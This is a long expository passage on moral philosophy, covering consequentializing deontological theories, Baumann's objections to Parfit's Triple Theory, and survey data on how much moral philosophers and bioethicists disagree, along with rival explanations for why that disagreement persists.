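Defenders say that these numbers measure what each person has most reason to prefer. That can differ from how good the outcomes are overall, and from how good they are for Ruth, who might profit from the killing. Parents can reasonably prefer their own children's safety to that of other children, and people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. A deontologist can answer that Ruth should prefer not to kill because killing is wrong, so her preference cannot be what makes it wrong. W. D. Ross made a similar objection about broken promises. Christopher Howard objects that the ranking makes Ruth's reason for not killing a self-indulgent wish to keep her hands clean, when the real reason is the value of the victim. Defenders reply that respect for the victim may be what makes it right for Ruth to rank the outcomes as she does, which means accepting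 much of the Kantian's explanation as well as the verdict.

### Theories that resist the method

Brown denies that a theory with a separate ranking for each person is consequentialist, because consequentialists tell everyone to maximize the same thing, the good. Brown also finds theories that no ranking can reproduce, even for a single person.

Some of these theories allow moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. For example, if violating a right is always wrong, someone who cannot avoid violating one right or another has no permissible option. But a consequentialist has to permit an act if no other available outcome is better than the one it leads to, and among a limited number of outcomes there is always at least one such outcome. One proposed way out is a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but it is doubtful that a circular ranking could be a ranking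 of how good outcomes are. James Dreier, who defends consequentializing, replies instead that theories with such dilemmas are implausible.

Other theories require only that people do well enough. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much welfare as the best alternative. When the options produce 120, 100 and 80, the cutoff is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong. To match these verdicts, a consequentialist must rank 100 above 80. Now replace the option worth 120 with one worth 60. The cutoff falls to 80, so the option worth 80 becomes right even though the option worth 100 is still available. No fixed ranking gives both results if people must always choose the best option.

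Brown counts these failures in consequentialism's favor, because a theory that could fit any set of verdicts would have no content. A near match may be good enough for people who just want a more attractive version of consequentialism.

The same trick can turn utilitarianism into a kind of Kantianism, if someone claims that an act respects humanity if and only if it produces the most happiness. Benjamin Sachs has suggested an even cruder method, which is to list a command for every case a consequentialist has ruled on. Matches made this way are not evidence for either theory, just as copying another student's answers does not make them more likely to be correct.

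### Whether the explanation matters

Dreier thinks theories that necessarily give the same verdicts differ only in the way Celsius and Fahrenheit do. If so, people who agree on all verdicts have nothing left to disagree about.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that two people can disagree about something real even if the disagreement never affects what they do. Some theologians have held that acts are right because God wills them, and that God, being good, wills the greatest happiness. They can agree with an atheist utilitarian about every act. But if they became convinced that God wants us to torture children for fun, they would have to conclude that doing so is right, and the atheist would not.

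Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, represent a moral theory by specifying which properties of the options matter and how they matter. Two theories can therefore recommend the same acts for different reasons. Dietrich and List compare this to underdetermination in the philosophy of science, in which incompatible theories fit all the same evidence. In Copernicus's time, for instance, the available observations did not settle whether he or Ptolemy was right about the planets.

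### The dilemma for Parfit

Parfit meant his three theories to agree because of what each implies, not because one copies another. Baumann (2021, *In Search of the Trinity*) grants for the sake of argument that Parfit succeeded, and asks how many theories remain. Parfit's image of people climbing one mountain from different sides suggests three, but the Triple Theory is supposed to be one. Baumann argues that neither answer gives Parfit what he wanted.

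If there are three theories, they share their verdicts but explain them in incompatible ways. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, had already turned this into an argument against Parfit:

1. If two moral theories fit the same evidence equally well, it is equally reasonable to believe either.
2. In that case, we have no reason to say that one is true and the other is not.
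3. Theories that contradict each other cannot both be true.
4. If two theories cannot both be true and we have no reason to favor either, we should not regard either as true.
5. The best Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist theories fit the same evidence but contradict each other about why acts are wrong.
6. So we should not regard any of them as true.

Realists usually welcome cases on which moral theories disagree, because those cases might show which theory is right. If Parfit's argument succeeded, there would be no such cases. Trolley problems, for example, could no longer help anyone choose between Kant's theory and consequentialism, because both would imply the same answer to each problem.

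Most realists can resist the argument. They can say that one theory might be simpler than the others, or might have more plausible implications about what makes a life or a character good. They can also say that one of the theories is true even if we will never know which. Baumann says the argument is aimed only at Parfit, who cannot easily use these replies. If simplicity favored one theory, it would count against the other two, and Parfit had hoped to reconcile all three. He also held that if people would still disagree deeply in ideal conditions, we could not rationally believe that there are moral truths to find.

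Parfit also wrote that we can defend our ability to recognize some moral truths if people in ideal conditions would sufficiently agree about *which* acts are wrong. Baumann finds this arbitrary. If disagreement about which acts are wrong threatens moral truth, disagreement about why they are wrong should too, and it is hard to trust a verdict when we do not know what makes it correct.

This last worry seems exaggerated. In an example Baumann borrows, a passenger knows that a train is late without knowing whether to blame the engine, the signals or a shortage of staff. Likewise, as in Wedgwood's reply to Leiter, people can be sure that breaking promises is normally wrong without agreeing on why. The worry is more serious for verdicts that people accept mainly because a theory implies them, such as a surprising conclusion about how much we owe to future generations.

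Now suppose there is only one theory. Parfit called the Triple Theory "only one-third Consequentialist" and said that it is not consequentialist about why we should follow the best principles. Baumann replies that a theory without a consequentialist explanation is not consequentialist at all. Commentators also disagree about which of the three traditions dominates the theory. Charles Larmore thinks the Kantian part is the most basic, Scanlon favors the contractualist part, and Herman finds the result strongly consequentialist. Whoever is right, most moral theorists would have to give up what they believe about why acts are wrong. They might have good reasons to do so, but they would then be accepting a new theory, and Parfit could not count their old theories as three independent sources of support for it.

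Baumann considers whether each tradition might supply part of the explanation, but objects that each explanation is supposed to pick out all the right principles without help from the others. When a consequentialist explains why an act is wrong, Kantians do not usually accept that explanation and add their own. Doing so would mean giving up the claim that theirs is the correct one.

### From familiar cases to new ones

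If three theories led independently to the same verdict, their agreement would give it some support. But in *Looking Back and Ahead*, the last chapter of the same book, Baumann suggests that rival theories have grown closer partly because their defenders kept revising them to meet objections. Mill ranked some pleasures above others, and G. E. Moore counted goods besides pleasure. Many deontologists gave up absolute rules. Ross, for example, could not believe that we must keep a promise however terrible the consequences. Such revisions, like Parfit's own, make agreement likely about the cases that philosophers discuss most, whether or not any of the theories is true.

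People who agree on what to do for different reasons may still disagree about a new case. Suppose two members of a research ethics committee have always insisted that researchers get consent, one because she thinks using people without their consent is wrong in itself, and the other because he wants to protect them from harm. They have voted the same way on every study so far. Then a researcher asks to use old blood samples from donors who can't be identified or contacted, and whom the study cannot harm. The second member sees no reason to require consent, while the first may vote to refuse. Anyone could have predicted this disagreement from their reasons, but not from their past votes.

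## How much moral philosophers disagree, according to surveys

Surveys suggest that moral philosophers split almost evenly over moral theories, while large majorities agree on most of the practical questions researchers have asked them. It is less clear that those who agree reached their opinions independently.

### The 2020 PhilPapers Survey

In 2020 the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed their colleagues through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. They invited 7,685 people to answer at least 50 multiple-choice questions, and 1,785 did. The totals on PhilPeople are 37% for virtue ethics, 32% for deontology and 31% for consequentialism, but these include people who chose more than one of the three, as about 15% did. Virtue ethics was also the most common single choice, with 25.0% of respondents, but more people chose only consequentialism (21.4%) than only deontology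 (19.7%). The remaining third combined theories, took no position or wrote in another answer, most often "pluralism".

There was more agreement on most of the other moral questions:

| Question | Accept or lean toward |
|---|---|
| Status of morality | Realism 62%, anti-realism 26% |
| Switch case | Divert the trolley 63%, don't divert it 13% |
| Footbridge case | Push the man 22%, don't push him 56% |
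| Eating animals | Meat is permissible 48%, only products such as milk and eggs are 26%, neither is 18% |
| First-trimester abortion | Permissible 82%, impermissible 13% |
| Capital punishment | Permissible 18%, impermissible 75% |
| Human genetic engineering | Permissible 64%, impermissible 19% |

The majority who favor moral realism disagree about what moral facts are. When Bourget and Chalmers offered more specific options, 32% chose the view that moral facts are part of the natural world, and 27% chose the view that they are facts of a different kind. A third of respondents also leaned toward particularism, which denies that morality depends on general principles. These philosophers may think that Kantians and utilitarians are arguing over a general principle that doesn't exist.

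The footbridge answers show that the theory a philosopher endorses can be a poor guide to their verdict on a case. Consequentialism was endorsed by 532 respondents, alone or with another theory, but only 382 respondents said to push, so at least 150 consequentialists did not say to push. Some may be rule consequentialists, and others may have combined consequentialism with a theory that forbids pushing.

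Nearly a quarter of respondents gave neither of the main answers to the switch case, perhaps partly because they were asked what one *ought* to do. Someone who thinks that diverting the trolley is permissible but not required has no natural answer to that question. The order of the switch and footbridge cases also affected the results. Among those who took a side on the switch, 89% favored diverting the trolley when the cases came in one order, compared with 78% in the other. The published tables conflict about which order had which effect, but the more detailed breakdown and the accompanying commentary indicate that philosophers who refused to push were less willing to divert the trolley if they had seen the footbridge first. Bourget and Chalmers tested thousands of other pairs of questions and found hardly any effects of this size, which suggests that philosophers' answers are not generally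 this unstable.

Eating meat divides philosophers more than any other practical question in the table. About 45% think it wrong in ordinary circumstances, and 48% do not. By Cosker-Rowland's standard, this split is even enough that philosophers should suspend judgment. Among respondents who work on normative ethics, the share who think eating meat wrong is only slightly higher, at 49%. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. It also found ethicists somewhat more demanding on some issues, including vegetarianism and charity.

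### Changes since 2009

Bourget and Chalmers ran a smaller survey in 2009, mostly at highly ranked departments. PhilPapers checks whether opinion has changed by comparing those 99 departments with 100 similar ones in 2020, and separately by comparing the answers of people who took part both times. These figures count only respondents who endorsed a single theory.

| | Comparable departments, 2009 | Comparable departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
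|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Other, including combinations and skipped questions | 32.3% | 38.0% | 31.8% | 36.8% |

These results show no sign of philosophers converging on a theory. Deontology and consequentialism both lost support, and virtue ethics gained only among people who answered both surveys. Some of the losses may not be real, because the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several theories, and anyone who did so was counted in the last row. The change in the form would not explain why consequentialism lost so much more than deontology among people who answered both surveys, or why virtue ethics gained among them.

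These figures also bear on Leiter's claim that philosophers hardly ever change sides. Consequentialism's share among the same people fell by 5.7 points, so at least 19% of those who endorsed it alone in 2009 no longer did so in 2020. We cannot tell how many of them became Kantians and how many only added a second theory. On most questions, the net change among the same people was under two points. This fits Leiter's claim, but people who moved in opposite directions cancel out in net figures.

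Opinion on the switch case changed more. Among people who answered twice, support for diverting the trolley fell from 74.8% to 67.4%, and opposition rose from 6.2% to 10.7%. Thomson's change of mind in 2008 may have persuaded some of them, but nobody asked for their reasons. At comparable departments, support for moral realism rose from 56.4% to 59.9%.

Specialists in normative ethics are also divided about theory. Balg (2023), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Education*, reports that 27% of the specialists surveyed in 2020 favored deontology, 20% consequentialism and 17% virtue ethics. In 2009 the figures were 35%, 23% and 12%, so deontology's lead over consequentialism shrank from twelve points to seven. Balg concludes that controversy seems to have increased. The change in the survey form may also explain part of this, but it is hard to find evidence of convergence in these numbers. Specialists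 also rank the theories differently from the profession as a whole, where virtue ethics comes first.

### Boespflug's surveys of ethicists

The PhilPapers Survey covers all of philosophy and has only a few questions about practical ethics. The philosopher Mark Boespflug asked ethicists about roughly 100 moral and legal issues in two surveys, which he reported in the journal *Episteme*. The web page *ethics data* has charts of the results.

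Boespflug recruited participants for the first survey through two philosophy blogs, one of them Leiter's. He counted only the 364 who had a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy. About nine in ten of them claimed some area of ethics as a specialization or competence. Because any reader of the blogs could choose to take part, he then ran a second survey with a better sample. He randomly picked 10 universities with doctoral programs and 18 colleges, all American, and invited their 136 ethicists, of whom 48 took part.

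Boespflug thought the first group "could scarcely be more evenly balanced" on moral theory. In the second group, 42.5% (only about 20 people) accepted or leaned toward virtue ethics, well above the share for any rival theory. Ethicists also disagreed about what justifies punishment.

The philosophers surveyed agreed much more about what to do. Among those in the first survey who took a side, 91% thought abortion should be legal in the first trimester and 82.5% in the second, but only 51% in the third. Of the specialists on punishment, 85% thought capital punishment should be illegal. About 80% of the specialists on assisted dying thought voluntary euthanasia permissible, a slightly smaller share than among participants generally. In the second survey, 98% thought governments justified in allowing same-sex marriage. Everyone in that survey condemned slavery, dangerous child labor, and imprisoning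 or killing people for their religious beliefs. More than 97% condemned foot binding, female circumcision and torture as a punishment, so at most one of the 48 participants dissented on each.

The ethicists split roughly evenly on only a few practical questions. Besides third-trimester abortion, these included whether employers and universities may give preference to people because of their race or gender, whether zoos may keep animals, whether to bring back extinct species, and whether to cut police funding. Most thought it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, but the answers changed a lot when Boespflug asked about humanely raised meat. The near-even split over meat in the PhilPapers Survey may therefore partly reflect different ideas of what counts as "ordinary circumstances".

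Two features of the surveys make the agreement look larger. First, most of the percentages leave out people who were unsure. Leaving them out of the PhilPapers figures would raise opposition to capital punishment from 75% to 81%. Second, the proportion of questions on which ethicists agree depends on which questions are asked. A list that includes slavery and background checks for gun buyers will produce more agreement than one made up of problems from recent journals. The first survey also sometimes asked only whether a practice should be legal, which people can answer without judging whether it is wrong. Boespflug corrected this in the second survey, and the majorities remained.

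He uses the results against skeptical arguments such as McGrath's. He concedes that if 15% of ethicists would keep capital punishment, perhaps the other 85% cannot claim to know that it should be abolished, but he thinks they can still be fairly confident. He argues that one dissenter in a group of 48 should worry the others no more than the few dissenting climate scientists worry their colleagues. This is a fair reply about the verdicts on which ethicists agree, if ethicists are the right people to count, but it doesn't give a Kantian or a utilitarian grounds for confidence in a theory.

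### Bioethicists

Bioethicists advise hospitals and governments, so their views have more direct effects than most philosophers' do. Many of them are not philosophers by training. Leah Pierson and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had spoken at the main American bioethics conference in 2021 or 2022 or belonged to an American training program in the field. Of 1,713 people, 824 completed the survey. According to *Survey bioethicists views on bioethical issues*, a summary of the results, 87% thought abortion permissible and 82% accepted selecting embryos to avoid a somewhat painful medical condition, but only 22% accepted selecting them for traits such as eye color. Respondents were more divided over whether clinicians may help patients end their own lives, which 59% accepted. Only 15% would permit payment for organs.

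A second survey, reported in *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists* (Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala 2024), collected answers from 200 people who had written for or edited bioethics journals, probably including many outside the United States. Of these, 77.5% agreed that abortion is permissible, and 73.5% accepted voluntary euthanasia. The death penalty had about as little support as it did among Boespflug's specialists, with 85.5% rejecting it. Almost everyone (95%) thought that patients should be free to refuse beneficial treatment. The most divisive questions concerned transgender people. For example, 35% favored puberty blockers for children with gender dysphoria, 33.5% opposed them, and the rest could not say. Research on great apes also divided respondents, with 33% for and 52% against.

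Experts on research ethics also agree on some questions and disagree on others. *Bioethicists’ Perspectives on Ethical Research*, which reports part of the American survey, found that respondents broadly opposed publishing instructions for making viruses that could cause a pandemic. They were divided over whether researchers working in poor countries may give participants only the standard of care available locally.

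Bioethicists and philosophers differ in which moral theories they favor. In a reply to the American survey listed on PhilArchive, Samuel Reis-Dennis complains of "disrespect for deontology", which had become the least accepted of the major approaches. Yet bioethicists and ethicists mostly agree about abortion and the death penalty, so groups that favor different theories can evidently still reach similar verdicts on familiar questions.

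However, *Bioethicists Today* (2024), the main paper on the American survey, reports that respondents' normative commitments predicted their views on particular issues. This could be because people derive those views from their theories, because they choose theories to suit their views, or because both come from something else, such as religion.

### Who answered, and what they could say

Most of the people invited to these surveys did not reply. The response rate was 23% for the PhilPapers Survey, 35% for Boespflug's second survey and 48% for the American bioethicists. In the PhilPapers Survey, men and specialists in fields such as metaphysics were more likely than others to reply. To estimate the effect, Bourget and Chalmers gave more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups. Support for virtue ethics then rose by about two points, and support for diverting the trolley fell by about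 three. These changes are small, but weighting can only correct for recorded differences. Philosophers who think multiple-choice questions are a poor way to do philosophy probably did not reply, and they might have unusual views on other matters too.

Bioethicists are also hard to survey because there is no agreed list of them. In another reply on PhilArchive, Ellen Fox and Jason Wasserman worry that the people Pierson and colleagues contacted do not represent the field. A survey could easily miss someone who advises a small hospital and never speaks at conferences.

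A more serious limitation of the PhilPapers Survey is that it mostly covers philosophy in English. Outside the main English-speaking countries, Bourget and Chalmers invited only people who had published in English. Of the 1,785 respondents, 1,004 worked in the United States, and 1,430 described themselves as analytic philosophers, the tradition that dominates English-speaking departments. The survey included no questions from non-Western traditions, so a Confucian ethicist would have had to choose "virtue ethics" or write something in. The survey may therefore understate how much the world's moral philosophers disagree, and the even split among three families of theories is partly a result of offering those three as options.

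Asking philosophers to choose among theories also measures their views only roughly. Some think consequences settle questions of public policy but that individuals must keep their promises even when breaking them would do somewhat more good. They could reasonably choose two theories or none. Others may treat virtue ethics as an account of good character that is compatible with a Kantian account of right action. If respondents read the options differently, the figures can show that no theory dominates, but not how far apart any two respondents are.

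Even simple questions can produce answers that misrepresent what respondents believe. In the American bioethics survey, surprisingly many respondents said that preventing a death is equally important whatever the person's age. Pierson suspects that some of them picked "equally important" because they were unsure how to choose between a baby, a child and a young adult. She thinks fewer would have endorsed the claim in a yes-or-no question.

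### Whether philosophers' opinions are independent

*Conciliating to avoid moral scepticism* argues that if disagreement can undermine our moral beliefs, agreement can support them. But agreement is weaker evidence when the same thing has influenced everyone who agrees. Elga imagines a group of advisers who always think alike. If one of them disagrees with you, that may make you less confident. Learning that a second one also disagrees gives you no new evidence, since you already knew that the two would agree with each other.

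Moral philosophers have similar politics. Participants in Boespflug's surveys were about ten times as likely to be liberal as conservative, and about 25 times as likely to be very liberal as very conservative. In the PhilPapers Survey, 53% preferred socialism and 30% capitalism. According to a passage quoted in *At the Table or On the Menu* (Cranston 2024), 87% of the American bioethicists were liberal, compared with 25% of the public. Robert Cranston, a physician writing for a Christian medical association, thinks this confirms that the field does not represent religious or conservative people. If liberals tend to hold certain views about abortion, guns and the death penalty before studying philosophy, the majorities on these issues may mainly show that the profession attracts liberals.

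Boespflug replies that additional opinions deserve some weight even when they are not fully independent. He also finds it odd to accuse ethicists of groupthink, since skeptics had always complained that ethicists agree on nothing. This is a good point against a skeptic who makes both complaints about the same questions, but the same people can easily think alike about gun laws while disagreeing about Kant.

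His third reply appeals to that division over theory. He asks why groupthink, if ethicists suffered from it, has not spread to theory. He also argues that if ethicists work out their verdicts from different theories, their agreement is at least partly independent. But this assumes that the verdicts come from the theories. If they came from shared politics instead, we would still expect ethicists to agree on verdicts and disagree about theory, because Kantianism and consequentialism do not belong to the left or the right.

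Boespflug's most direct reply is that conservative participants often did not give conservative answers. These are the percentages of conservatives who took the more liberal position, among those who took a side:

| Position | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| First-trimester abortion should be legal | 11% | 75% |
| Physician-assisted dying is permissible | 21% | 67% |
| Capital punishment should be illegal | 47% | 0% |
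| Governments are justified in allowing same-sex marriage | 55% | 75% |
| Firearm laws should be stricter | 55% | 25% |

These figures come from very few people. Most of the percentages for the second survey are multiples of 25, which suggests that it included only four conservatives, and those for the first fit a group of about 20. Such small groups would explain why the two surveys give such different results. To find out whether politics matters, we also have to compare conservatives with everyone else, not just show that they disagree among themselves. Politics predicted people's answers very well on at least one question. In the first survey, only 11% of conservatives thought that first-trimester abortion should be legal, compared with 91% of all participants who took a side.

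Views on abortion and euthanasia also vary with religious belief. Räsänen and colleagues found that 60.5% of theists in their survey disagreed that abortion is permissible, compared with 10% of atheists. For voluntary euthanasia, the figures were 75% and 3.7%. In the PhilPapers Survey, the correlation between believing in God and thinking abortion permissible was −0.65, where −1 would mean that the two answers were perfectly opposed. Thinking abortion permissible also had a correlation of −0.44 with believing in a kind of free will that is incompatible with determinism, which was stronger than its correlation with any of the three families of moral theories.

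Since 67% of the respondents were atheists, much of their agreement about abortion may come from their agreement about God. This doesn't make them wrong about either, and atheism might be a good reason to reject some arguments against abortion. But if a Kantian and a utilitarian both think abortion is permissible because they don't believe in souls, they are relying on the same reason.

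## Rival explanations of why philosophers keep disagreeing

Shared politics and shared atheism may explain why moral philosophers agree about abortion, but not why the same people, who have read the same arguments, split three ways over moral theory. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers discusses seven possible reasons why philosophers have converged so little on their biggest questions, and other writers have suggested more that are specific to ethics. It matters which reasons are right, because better reasoners should disagree less if the cause is the difficulty of the subject, but better reasoning might change very little if moral philosophers disagree because they care about different things.

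### No truth to find

Chalmers compares objective truth to a magnet that tends to draw inquirers toward it, so we should not expect their opinions to converge where there is no such truth. He has some sympathy for this explanation of moral disagreement, which Leiter also gives.

An absence of moral truth would not by itself produce disagreement. No objective fact settles how a bishop should move in chess, yet chess players all agree about it. Anti-realists therefore have to explain why people's moral attitudes differ, and they usually appeal to upbringing or psychological needs. Philosophers also disagree stubbornly about subjects where anti-realism is much less popular. More than 80% of respondents to the 2009 PhilPapers Survey favored the same answer on only one of its 30 questions, agreeing that an external world exists and that skepticism about it is mistaken. If philosophers disagree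 about free will for some reason other than a lack of truth, they might disagree about ethics for the same reason.

Even if there is no moral truth, better reasoners would correct their factual and logical mistakes, which would end some disputes. The rest would continue unless human beings had the same basic attitudes. An anti-realist who thinks they do can expect as much convergence as any realist, so convergence would not refute anti-realism.

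### A young subject

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit could think of very few people before the 20th century who had made non-religious ethics their life's work. The Buddha, Confucius, some Greeks and Romans, Hume, and Sidgwick might count. He thought that many people began studying the subject systematically only around 1960. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his suggestion is that religion held back moral inquiry much as it held back the study of nature before the scientific revolution, so it is too early to give up hope of agreement.

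Most philosophers are now atheists, yet they moved no closer to agreement on a moral theory between the 2009 and 2020 surveys. Eleven years is a short time, however, and Parfit could say that even two generations are not enough. A more serious difficulty is that other branches of philosophy have been secular for longer and have not settled their main questions. For example, philosophers have long argued about what justifies a belief, and in the 2009 survey 43% favored one of the two main answers and 26% the other, with the rest undecided or choosing something else.

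If Parfit is right, philosophers should slowly converge on moral theories as well as verdicts, and better reasoners should do so sooner. Another century of secular ethics with no movement toward agreement would be strong evidence against his view.

### Minds poorly suited to philosophy

Philosophers may keep disagreeing because people are bad at philosophy. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quotes Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, who speculates that the human brain is unsuited to philosophical work and that our most celebrated philosophers are "like dogs walking on their hind legs", barely able to do it at all.

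One argument that humans lack the intelligence philosophy requires appeals to evolution. Being good at philosophy probably didn't help our ancestors have more surviving children, so natural selection would not have made us good at it. Chalmers points out that the same seems true of abstract mathematics, which some people do very well. The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen argues from probability. If human intelligence were far above the level philosophy requires, we would have made more progress by now, and it would be a strange coincidence if we were exactly at that level. So we are probably below it. Chalmers replies that we already seem to be in that "strange" position in science and mathematics, where people can answer very hard questions, but only just.

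If weak reasoning explains why philosophers disagree, we might expect the more careful thinkers among them to favor one theory. Byrd (2022), in *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, tested something close to this. He gave 705 people, about 280 of whom had a doctorate in philosophy or were studying for one, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who resisted the tempting answers were less likely to believe in God (the correlation was −0.35) and more likely to favor diverting the trolley (0.19), although the trolley correlation disappeared once Byrd controlled for education, personality and other differences. Their scores had no correlation with whether they preferred consequentialism or deontology.

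Results from a test of whether people catch small mistakes make it harder to claim that Kantians or utilitarians hold their view because they have not stopped to think, but they cannot show what a far more capable mind would conclude. On Bostrom's explanation, humans would keep disagreeing even if they tried harder, and only much more intelligent reasoners would converge, assuming there is a truth to find.

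### Facts, self-interest and religion

Many moral disputes, like the one over the death penalty, are partly about non-moral facts. Religious disagreement works partly the same way, since theists and atheists who came to agree about God would probably disagree less about abortion. People also have a motive to reject moral views that condemn the way they live, which may be why they disagree more about ethics than about subjects where they have less at stake.

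To find out how much disagreement would remain without these causes, researchers have looked for people who disagree about an act but agree about the facts. The American philosopher Richard Brandt tried this among the Hopi of Arizona and published the results in *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Hopi children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. Hopi adults did not object, though most white Americans would have. Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference but found none. The Hopi did not believe, for example, that birds felt no pain or that they would be rewarded in an afterlife. He concluded that the two groups had different basic attitudes. Michele Moody-Adams has replied that an act can mean different things in different cultures, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether both groups are judging the same thing.

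John Doris and Alexandra Plakias use an American case from research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett. White southerners are more accepting than white northerners of violence in response to an insult. In one experiment, Cohen and Nisbett sent employers letters from an invented job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight over his fiancée. Southern employers replied more sympathetically than northern ones, but there was no such difference when the applicant admitted stealing cars. Cohen and Nisbett trace this "culture of honor" to settlers from herding societies, such as Scotland, where a reputation for violent revenge deterred livestock thieves.

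Doris and Plakias argue that neither side seems to be missing a fact, so this disagreement might persist even in ideal conditions. They acknowledge that this conclusion is tentative. Most people in these studies had presumably never tried to make their moral views systematic, and we do not know what they would think if they did. A southerner might also trust his views about insults less if he learned that they came from the need to protect cattle.

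Philosophers have spent years making their views systematic, yet they still disagree about the footbridge case. Ignorance of the facts cannot explain this, since both sides accept that pushing the man would save the five. Better information would therefore probably bring people closer on the death penalty or euthanasia, but do much less to settle which moral theory is true.

### Temperament and training

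Arguments rarely force philosophers to give up a theory. Chalmers thinks this is because almost every argument for a strong philosophical conclusion has a premise that opponents can reject with few drawbacks. When critics find a counterexample, supporters refine the theory, as utilitarians did with two-level views. Personality can therefore influence which theory someone prefers. The American philosopher and psychologist William James described the history of philosophy as largely "a certain clash of human temperaments".

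In *The psychology of philosophy* (2021), Yaden and Anderson looked for links between philosophers' views and their psychological traits and experiences. They gave 314 philosophers, 264 of them professors, the questions from the 2009 PhilPapers Survey and also asked about their personality, mental health, interests and experiences. Philosophers who were more interested in numerical information, such as tables and graphs in newspapers, were more likely to be consequentialists (a correlation of 0.22) and less likely to be virtue ethicists (−0.25). Self-rated skill with numbers made no significant difference. Those who reported a life-changing religious experience were more likely to favor virtue ethics (0.22) and moral realism (0.21), and less likely to favor consequentialism (−0.21). Those who used psychedelic drugs more often were less likely to be moral realists (−0.21).

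These effects are modest. A correlation of 0.22 means that interest in numbers accounts for about 5% of the variation in support for consequentialism. Supporting consequentialism could also cause the interest in numbers, if consequentialists come to find statistics more useful.

None of the five personality traits that Yaden and Anderson measured, such as agreeableness and neuroticism, reliably predicted any philosophical view, and neither did age or gender. But they measured each trait with only two questions and applied a strict correction to avoid chance findings. With 314 people, only correlations of about 0.19 or more could pass that correction, so weaker effects may well exist. In *Thinking differently*, McKee, Boulhadi and colleagues studied 1,254 people and found that those who formed more vivid mental images were less likely to say that diverting the trolley is permissible but not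 obligatory, whether or not they had training in philosophy.

Training may matter as well. In Yaden and Anderson's sample, philosophers in the analytic tradition were more likely to favor diverting the trolley (0.23). Students also learn from their teachers which positions to take seriously. Outside ethics, for example, the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact was unpopular for decades after W. V. Quine attacked it. Chalmers attributes this partly to Quine's standing in the profession and his influence on graduate students.

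If temperament and training distort how people judge arguments, better reasoners could notice the distortion and correct it. But temperament and training may instead supply the intuitions from which moral reasoning starts. In that case, philosophers with different temperaments could reason perfectly and still reach different theories, as Horn fears.

### The profession

Academic philosophers also have professional reasons to disagree. A paper that defends Kant using only his own arguments is hard to publish. Chalmers suggests that philosophers may gain more from dissent than scientists do, and may demand more of an argument before accepting its conclusion. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) adds that philosophers have divided their work into small questions, as scientists have, but are highly suspicious of taking other experts' findings for granted. If philosophers don't build on each other's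 results, their answers to small questions won't combine to answer larger ones.

Professional rewards cannot fully explain why philosophers disagree, because they also disagreed in the PhilPapers surveys. Those surveys were anonymous by default, and nobody could gain a publication by disagreeing in them. Some philosophers may have come to believe positions they first took up for their careers, but Chalmers doubts that incentives alone explain so much disagreement.

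Philosophers also stop counting a question as philosophical once someone finds a reliable way to answer it. Physics, psychology, linguistics and economics all grew out of philosophy, and many answerable questions now belong to those fields. In ethics, questions can drop out of debate without becoming part of a science. For example, philosophers rarely debate slavery now because they agree about it. The questions they still debate therefore always make the subject look less successful than it has been.

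If their reasoning improved, philosophers might settle many questions but replace them with new ones, and so seem to disagree as much as ever. This would explain why they still disagree about something, but not why the dispute between Kantians and utilitarians has lasted for more than two centuries when other disputes have ended. To tell whether philosophers were converging, we would have to follow their answers to a fixed list of questions over a long period.

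### Whether moral progress shows convergence on the truth

Slavery is one of many subjects on which moral opinion has changed dramatically. The American philosopher Michael Huemer, in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), treats the direction of these changes as evidence for moral realism. By "liberalism" he means a broad outlook that recognizes people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. He cites these trends, among others:

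- Estimates suggest that 10–30% of deaths in small-scale societies were killings, mostly in war. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today.
- Every country has outlawed slavery, most of them within the past two centuries.
- By modern standards, no country was a genuine democracy in 1800. About half are now.

Huemer argues that chance cannot explain why moral opinion has moved in the same direction for centuries, on many issues and in nearly every society. Genetic evolution is too slow to explain changes such as the decline of American racism in the 1960s. He also finds separate explanations for separate events inadequate. Lincoln freed slaves partly to win a war, but this does not explain why slavery ended everywhere else. Slavery may have suited farming better than industry, but we would need other economic explanations for why women got the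 vote and why governments gave up torture, and it would be a coincidence if all of these causes pushed opinion in the same direction.

His own explanation is that liberalism is correct, and that people have slowly overcome the biases that hid this from them. We would expect both culture and evolution to make people favor their own group, so a belief in everyone's equality looks more like the product of reflection. He also notes a similar pattern in beliefs about nature, where societies started from very different myths and gradually converged on the same science.

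MacAskill and Moorhouse, in the Forethought essay, accept that moral views have improved on many issues but doubt that this gives much reason to expect convergence on the truth. They offer three other explanations:

- **Historical accident.** There may have been one great wave of liberal change that could easily have gone differently. If China had industrialized first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be more authoritarian.
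- **Economic conditions.** Surveys find that societies become more secular and place more value on self-expression as they industrialize and then move beyond industry. Liberal societies may also do better economically. If so, the trend could stop or reverse once human labor is no longer worth much.
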